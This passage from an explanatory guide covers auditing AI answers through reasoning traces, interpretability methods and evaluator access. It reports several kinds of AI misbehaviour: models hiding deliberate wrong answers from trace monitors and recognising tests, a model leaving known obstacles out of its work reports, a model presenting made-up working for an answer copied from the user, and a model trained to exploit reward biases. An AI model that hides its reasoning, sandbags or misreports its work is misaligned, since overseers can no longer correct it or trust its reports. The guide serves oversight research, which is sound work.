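The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. Suppose the user's expectation changed 40 of 100 growth-rate answers, and the monitor gives these verdicts:

| | Monitor says it had an effect | Monitor says it had no effect |
|---|---|---|
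| Expectation changed the answer (40) | 32 | 8 |
| Expectation didn't change the answer (60) | 6 | 54 |

The rates are 32/40 = 0.8 and 54/60 = 0.9, so the score is 0.72. A monitor that always output "no effect" would be right 60% of the time but score zero. One that guessed at random with equal odds would score about 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors with access to the trace did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning at length could sometimes match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, the small model used more computing power in doing so, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

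Most of the models were fairly monitorable on average, but scores were very low on one test, which measured whether a model's trace reveals that it is trying to please the user. A reviewer tests for this same influence with "I expect about 11%", so a good average score is weak evidence that the trace would reveal it.

The researchers also asked the model about its answer afterwards, with the original trace still available to it. A typical question was whether it had meaningfully used the hint. This helped the monitor, especially when the first trace was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so a reviewer who can't see the new trace misses the more informative part of the response. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

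### Whether a model can control its trace

A trace is better evidence if the model can't easily tailor it. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published a study of controllability, their term for a model's ability to control the properties of its own trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains that the researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace to each one, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

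OpenAI reports that what it calls current frontier models score between 0.1% and 15.4% on controlling their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a range that extends to 36.1%, the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was more than a year old by then, so OpenAI may not have counted it as current. The same models controlled their visible answers much better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. In one case, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, noted the mistake in its trace, and then used the word four more times.

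Larger models had somewhat more control over their traces. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced that control, and reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

The researchers acknowledge that the test is a stand-in for whether a model can conceal a bad reason for an answer. A model might be good at that and bad at avoiding capital letters, or the reverse. But a model that can't keep one word out of its trace probably can't write a convincing false trace either, so the low scores were reassuring at the time.

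### The change with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better on the same test. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, versus 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, so the 60.9% isn't directly comparable to the range from March.

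Monitorability also fell, mostly because Astra writes shorter traces than Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when Astra wrote long traces. It remained in a test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the trace looked independent of the opinion. A reviewer who added "I expect about 11%" to the growth-rate question might see something similar.

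However, final answers from Astra, the newer model, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This change runs counter to the usual assumption that the trace is franker than the answer, so somebody with access to the trace should still read the visible answer for such acknowledgments.

Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI cites work by AISI suggesting that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, may have grown about tenfold. For example, a newer model may be able to calculate a growth rate without writing any steps, where an older one would have needed several.

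In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace made the trace shorter. A reviewer should therefore not mention the review in the prompt.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra and Sol to get questions wrong on purpose and hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. An innocent-looking trace is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol. The result doesn't show that Astra normally hides its reasons, because an ordinary user asking for a growth rate doesn't tell it to hide anything.

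Astra can still leave only so much out of its trace. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out long working, a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions always detected the work. This fits METR's 2025 finding that models had to write down steps they couldn't do otherwise.

### The argument over recurrent depth

People disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor, and much of the argument concerns a design called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and then produces the next token. If it needs more calculation than one pass allows, it has to write something down and continue from there. With recurrent depth, the model can send its intermediate numbers through some of the layers again before it writes anything. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan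 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes this as several rounds of processing on one query, with no written account of each round.

If a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them four times, each token gets as much computation as 250 layers would give it (50 + 4 × 50), but the reviewer has no extra text to read. For the growth-rate question, the model might divide 410 by 240 in one pass and take the fourth root in the next, then write only "14.3%".

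According to Infobae, the news site The Information reported shortly before the release that OpenAI had used a technique of this kind in developing Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but gave no details. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that he had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability. OpenAI did publish the unfavourable results.

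OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in Astra's controllability, and fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the content of traces to any significant extent. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with the ability to answer without a trace. Unusually, controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, which had reduced it in the open model studied in March. OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it released Astra.

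*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The post also suggests that newer training data may contain many examples of AI companies monitoring traces, a possible cause that OpenAI had not considered. The news site Forkast goes further and presents less legible traces as a direct drawback of recurrent depth, but offers no experiment to support this.

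The post also notes that OpenAI's explanation, if true, would be the more worrying one. A company can drop a design that makes traces less useful, but it is unlikely to stop making its models more capable. To settle the matter, someone would have to train two versions of the same model, one with recurrent depth and one without, and compare their traces, which only OpenAI could do for Astra.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how training had changed from GPT-5 to Astra. Inc. Russia reported that the study linked the loss of transparency to greater capability, training methods, efforts to save computing power, and architecture. This seems to contradict the September statement, but that statement was about control over the trace, while the study may be about how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Recurrent depth could plausibly affect how much the model leaves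 unwritten without affecting control over the trace.

The study also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. Controllability is therefore an indirect sign of risk, and a score of 60.9% doesn't mean 60.9% of Astra's traces are misleading.

Exame describes another result from November, in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. The models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of its coding tool. A reviewer who reads only traces from artificial test questions may therefore get a poor idea of how the model reasons for customers.

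OpenAI said in September that it would not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well. The next public version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations, according to OpenAI's summary of the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi. Mowshowitz expects trace monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both the trace and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

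Mowshowitz is thinking of a model that works against its developer. Somebody checking ordinary answers may care more that, according to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. If a visible report leaves out that the 2021 accounts were missing, the trace may be the only place this appears.

### Weighing an admission against silence

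An admission in the trace is strong evidence that a factor played a part, while silence is weak evidence that it didn't. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that "I expect about 11%" changed an answer. The model's traces admit such an influence in 40% of the cases where it was real, and in 2% of the cases where it wasn't. If the trace contains an admission, the chance rises to

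(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 90%.

If the trace is silent, it falls to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 21%.

So the admission nearly settles the question, and the silence hardly changes the reviewer's opinion.

The admission has to be unprompted. When Mehta told models to report hints, they often appeared to report hints that weren't there, and at the rates in that test an admission would raise the chance only from 30% to 39%. It also has to indicate that the factor made a difference. "The user expects 11%, but the figures give 14.3%" doesn't qualify, because the expectation is mentioned but rejected.

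If a trace shows no sign of a shortcut, that is stronger evidence when the model could not have done the work without writing it down. When an answer depends on a long calculation and a full-length trace shows no shortcut, the model probably didn't take a complicated one, though it may still have followed a simple cue, such as the user's stated expectation. An empty trace supports neither conclusion. OpenAI can switch off Astra's reasoning to see which tasks the model manages without a trace, but the company has no plans to offer customers that setting, so an outside reviewer has to ask OpenAI for the results.

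Reading the trace can also mislead a reviewer. In a UK simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible excuse in the trace might also sway a human reader. A safer approach is to judge the actions or the visible derivation first and record a verdict before opening the trace.

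In the loan example, if the trace gives the postcode as the reason for rejecting an applicant, that is a serious finding, and the reviewer can confirm it by swapping the postcodes. The reviewer still has to make the swap if the trace mentions only income.

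## Looking inside the model with interpretability methods

Swapping two applicants' postcodes can show that the postcode affects a model's choice, but not how. Someone with access to the model's activations can follow the computation from the question to the answer and change it partway through. Interpretability methods are techniques for doing this in terms a person can understand.

Interpretability methods can distinguish a model that calculates the growth rate from one that copies Finance's 14.3%, even when both give the same reply. The calculated answer depends on activations that represent the two revenues, while the copied answer depends on activations that represent Finance's figure. Researchers could tell the models apart by altering each set of activations in turn and seeing whether the answer changes, without changing the user's prompt.

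Activations are hard to interpret because they are numbers without labels. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons (the units that produce many of its activations), so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The methods below differ mainly in how they turn activations into something readable.

### Tracing one answer through the model

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws a diagram, called an attribution graph, of the steps from a prompt to one token of the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

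1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information within each token position. The replacement consists of features, which are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. The totals then match, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
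3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the explanation.
5. They label the remaining features, largely by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
6. They suppress or add features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

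The third step uses a simple formula:

influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

A feature becomes active if its total input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, "first number ends in 6" contributes 1.0, and "second number ends in 9" contributes 1.2. Neither input is enough alone, so the feature becomes active only when both are present.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another straight from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and it answered "Sacramento", showing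 that the original model used the intermediate step, though this wasn't its only route to the answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known graph is for 36 + 59. It has two main paths, which run in parallel:

- One path works with rough sizes. It combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is near 92".
- The other works with last digits. It combines a 6 and a 9 into "the sum ends in 5".

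The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and that is the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in that longer conversation and found the same two paths, with nothing in the graph corresponding to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process.

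The model explained a vali​d way to add, but not the one it had used, like a student who adds mentally and then writes out the column method. The difference matters if someone uses the explanation to predict the model's mistakes. A person who carries digits may forget the 1 and get 85, while a model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit may go wrong in other ways.

Interventions partly supported the graph. As predicted, suppressing either last digit shut down the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model's exact answers were harder to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which would fit if it had used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn readers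 not to take such number patterns too seriously.

Addition is an unusually easy case, since researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. Even so, they had at first mislabelled some features after reading ordinary text examples. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The same feature was active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. Nobody can run every possible loan application, so a label such as "applicant lives in a poor area" would be much harder to verify.

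### Working backwards from the user's answer

The same work includes the earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoning backwards from a solution in the prompt. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, the model gets 0.8 for the cosine by dividing the user's 4 by 5, but its written working presents 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine.

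Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. For comparison, they gave the model a square root it could calculate, √0.64, with various suggested answers, and it always ended with the correct result.

A reviewer could have discovered part of this without the graph, by computing the cosine (about 0.755) on a calculator to find the error, and by changing the suggested answer and asking again. The graph also shows how the suggestion took effect, but not why the model used it at all. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which makes this an easier test than auditing an answer nobody has a theory about.

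Another case is closer to the judgements that a proof checker can't handle. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't name. Pregnancy was the strongest input to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a disorder of the bile system. This is good evidence about which facts led to the answer, but it doesn't show whether the medicine is right. In a similar case about chest pain, the researchers also couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses against each other.

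### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. A reviewer who asked for a graph of one particular answer could therefore well learn nothing useful.

The replacement models are also imperfect copies. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest one had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. This test was harder than ordinary text because it left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Error nodes fill these gaps in any single graph but don't explain them. For an obfuscated request to write malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

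A more serious gap for reviewers is that the graphs don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token position to another. They take the attention pattern as given, so they can show what information moved but not why. In one test, the user asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" mainly to the letter B next to the correct option, and left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. If a bank asked a model to choose between applicants A and B, the graph might well similarly omit the reason for the choice.

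### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a method that needs less compute, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens takes the activations at one layer and returns a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

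A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when someone nudges each number in the middle. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, to separate a general readiness to use a word from the quirks of a single text. For each layer,

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

word scores = W × norm(J × h).

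Here h stands for the activations at that layer, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token.

The researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It does appear in the lens at the middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, they exchanged "spider" for "ant". Suppose the activations contain s units in the spider direction and a units in the ant direction. The new activations are

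h + (a − s) × spider direction + (s − a) × ant direction.

If s is 5 and a is 1, this removes four units of spider, adds four of ant, and leaves everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, because the spider direction might contain a bit of "8" and so change the answer directly. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

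The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its list in that order. But in a wider test of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength, and number words were among the hardest to swap. The model may handle small whole numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture, so an auditor looking for the "four" or "five" in a growth-rate calculation could easily miss it.

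Two other experiments show how the lens can be misread. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked what language the passage was in, but had no effect when they asked the model to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the answer. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at roughly the right place, which requires some count of the characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. So a model choosing between loan applicants could be using their postcodes even if "postcode" doesn't appear.

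Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words. It doesn't show how the items in a list relate, so "postcode", "income" and "reject" wouldn't reveal whether postcode or income led to the rejection. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and the first third of the layers gives mostly noise. The researchers think the lens could flag records for closer inspection, but they don't claim that it would show every plan a model carries out.

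The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory of human consciousness, and the paper likens the words in the lens to the small part of brain activity that people can describe. A reviewer can ignore this comparison because it doesn't affect whether the swaps work. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes much the same view. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, he says that the method is clearly finding something significant, but that it is "easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis" of such results.

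### Probes and descriptions in words

A linear probe looks for one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance. It is a formula,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are activations. The researcher fits the other numbers to labelled examples. To build a probe for "the user has stated an expected answer", one would collect activations from several hundred prompts that contain such a statement and several hundred that don't, and fit the numbers so that only the first group scores above zero.

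Probes take little compute to run and can be very accurate. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes for deception on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. Their probe flagged between 95% and 99% of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then out of 100,000 replies the probe would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged replies would be deceptive.

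High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. If the applicant's postcode is in the prompt, a probe can probably recover it from the activations even when the model ignores it. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken steps, such as "China" in a question that implies the country without naming it, and split each probe into two parts. The part that J-lens words could express made up only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens words. Most of what these probes picked up therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

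Other researchers train models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One type answers questions about the activations. Another, the natural-language autoencoder, writes a description, and a second part has to reconstruct the activations from it. Such descriptions can express relations that a list of words can't, such as "the model suspects that the user's figure is wrong". But Gurnee and colleagues warn that they require more resources and carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning statements with no basis in the activations.

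The reviewer then has the original problem again, a fluent explanation that may be false. According to Pranav Viswanath, Nanda wasn't confident enough in natural-language autoencoders to treat their descriptions as the truth about Anthropic's case studies. Viswanath posted an informal test of one such autoencoder, in which he added parts of known concepts to a model's activations. When the added part lay outside what the J-lens can express, the model named the concept 0% of the time and the autoencoder named it nearly 100% of the time. That is encouraging, but naming one added concept is much easier than correctly describing the reasons behind a real answer.

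To check whether a describer uses the activations, a tester can give it the activations from one prompt and the text of another. If it still produces a plausible account of the text, that account comes from the words, not the activations. A describer that sees only activations needs a different control, because activations also carry information about the prompt's topic. The tester can use two prompts on the same topic for which the model is known to reach its answers in different ways, and see whether the descriptions reflect that difference.

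### What would make a result evidence

Suppose a developer reports that features for an applicant's postcode led its model to reject a loan. A labelled diagram would not be enough to establish this. A convincing study would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer picks 50 rejections that turn into approvals when someone swaps the postcode. Before touching the activations, it writes down which features it will suppress, at which layer and how strongly, and predicts that most of the 50 decisions will reverse.
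2. It suppresses the features and counts the reversals. Say there are 34.
3. As a control, it suppresses an equal number of equally active features that have nothing to do with postcodes. If this reverses 5 decisions, the postcode features are special. If it reverses 30, then almost any damage to the model changes its mind, and the 34 means little.
4. A second team repeats the study on new applicants, preferably with its own code.

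Published work meets these standards unevenly. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions. But Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable when exploring, but it makes an effect look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

Anthropic studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. One feature seemed to represent those biases. It was active in all 100 short chats that the researchers tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same messages without the chat format. This is a good control because it shows that the topic of the messages couldn't explain the feature's activity. The researchers also tested whether this feature and related ones influenced the model's behavior.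 The model tended to add an unrequested verse about its own poem, and suppressing these features cut the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

Outside criticism can also improve a study before a second team repeats it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes how two neuroscientists proposed extra experiments while Anthropic was still writing its paper. One would test whether a concept enters the lens all at once or gradually, and Anthropic added an analysis of this. However, Anthropic ran the new tests itself, on models whose internals the neuroscientists couldn't inspect.

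| Method | Access it needs | Can an outsider repeat it? | Check that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and a trained replacement model | On open-weight models, though training the replacement is expensive | Suppress the features in the original model, at a layer chosen beforehand |
| J-lens | Weights and activations | On open-weight models, sometimes with a personal computer | Swap one word for another and see whether the answer changes as predicted |
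| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | On open-weight models | Remove what the probe detects and see whether the answer changes |
| Description in words | Activations and a model trained to describe them | On open-weight models for which someone has trained a describer | Plant known concepts, and use activations that don't match the text |

For a closed model, a reviewer has to get access from the developer or rely on the developer's own results.

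### Why results from open models need a new test

Outsiders took up the J-lens within days. On 10 July, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that people could use it on 12 models through Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Nanda's commentary for Anthropic included a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *JLence* is a rewrite of the method from its description, run on four small models on a single Apple computer. This is a stronger check than rerunning Anthropic's code, because a bug in the original wouldn't carry over.

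The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to replicate the results on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This failure is a reason to test the lens on each model before assuming it works there. It doesn't refute the results for Claude, since Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger models and say they don't know whether small ones have the same structure.

A finding from one model may not transfer to a closed model, because features and lens directions are specific to one set of weights. Two models with the same design can store a concept in different directions if their training started from different random numbers, so a direction taken from one may have no effect in the other. Even within Anthropic's family of models, the success rate of spider-type swaps ranged from 54% to 70%. The closed model may also have a different design, and customers usually don't know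 which design it has. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the lens on models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, a design similar to the recurrent depth that OpenAI reportedly used in developing Astra.

An open model can still supply a hypothesis to test on the closed one. Suppose researchers find that telling an open model "I expect about 11%" leads it to miscount the years and reach 11.3%, as in derivation B. They could then tell the closed model "I expect about 13%", a figure that no whole number of years gives. If the closed model works the same way, its answer should stay at 14.3%, or perhaps move to 11.3%. If it simply adopts the user's figure, it should answer about 13%.

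A reviewer can write down the prediction and then run that test through the programming interface. An answer of 13% would count against the miscounting explanation for the closed model. Answers of 14.3% and 11.3% would fit it, but other computations could produce the same answers, and only someone with access to the closed model's activations could rule them out.

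## Obtaining access and reporting what was verified

A reviewer who needs the full trace or the activations has to get them from the developer, or persuade an authority with power over the developer to examine them. Either way, readers of the reviewer's report need to know which checks were done and which weren't.

### The case for more access

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this leaves too much untested. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study how it works and train it a little further to see what it can do. Documents about training and deployment help them decide where to look. In the loan example, the developer's records might include the results of postcode swaps its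 staff had already tried.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any model design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the interface is enough for only some questions.

Developers respond that deeper access could leak secrets. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Copying is also a concern. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

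Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These precautions have been enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to give METR access, but an accountant checking one client's use of a chatbot can't offer comparable ones.

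### Ways to get more than the interface returns

| Route | What the reviewer can get | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Complete records, notice of model changes, perhaps the trace behind a disputed answer | Customer and developer, by negotiation |
| Tests run by the developer | Results from full traces or activations | The developer, which runs the tests and reports the results |
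| Secure remote access | Results of the reviewer's own experiments on the model's internals | The developer, which decides what experiments to allow |
| Embedded evaluators | Traces, training data, unreleased models and staff interviews, depending on the agreement | The developer, which chooses the evaluators and can redact their reports |
| A trace split among auditors | A verdict on each part of the trace | The developer, which has to supply the trace |

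For a business, the most realistic way to get access is through a contract. The customer can ask for a dated model version, notice before it changes, and storage of every response. It can also ask the developer to show an agreed reviewer the trace behind any disputed answer. The customer should ask before signing, because the developer has little reason to agree afterwards. A small customer may have to accept the standard terms.

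If the developer won't release a trace, it may still run a test for the reviewer. The reviewer should first write down the test and the predicted result, and include some cases it has already run through the interface. If the developer's results for those cases don't match the reviewer's, one side has made a mistake or used a different model. The developer can also answer questions. For its review of a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence.

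A reviewer who receives material from a developer can still disagree with the developer's conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a later Anthropic report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and question framing.

With secure remote access, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The reviewer sends in experiments, such as suppressing the features for an applicant's postcode, and gets back the model's new answers. Casper and colleagues discuss technical safeguards of this general kind, along with physical and legal ones. Remote access protects the weights well, but the reviewer still has to trust that the developer ran the experiment on the right model. The reviewer can partly check this by repeating some ordinary questions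 through the public interface.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

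Other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against significant business ties of this sort in an open letter.

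Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its plan to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

In a separate project that began before the embedded team arrived, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions matter because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

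Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms, who could confirm or dispute METR's reading.

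The access produced a finding that outsiders couldn't have reached. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

OpenAI's program followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ widely:

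- Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether a reader could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will receive the available reasoning traces from training runs.
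- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say that this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that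 OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

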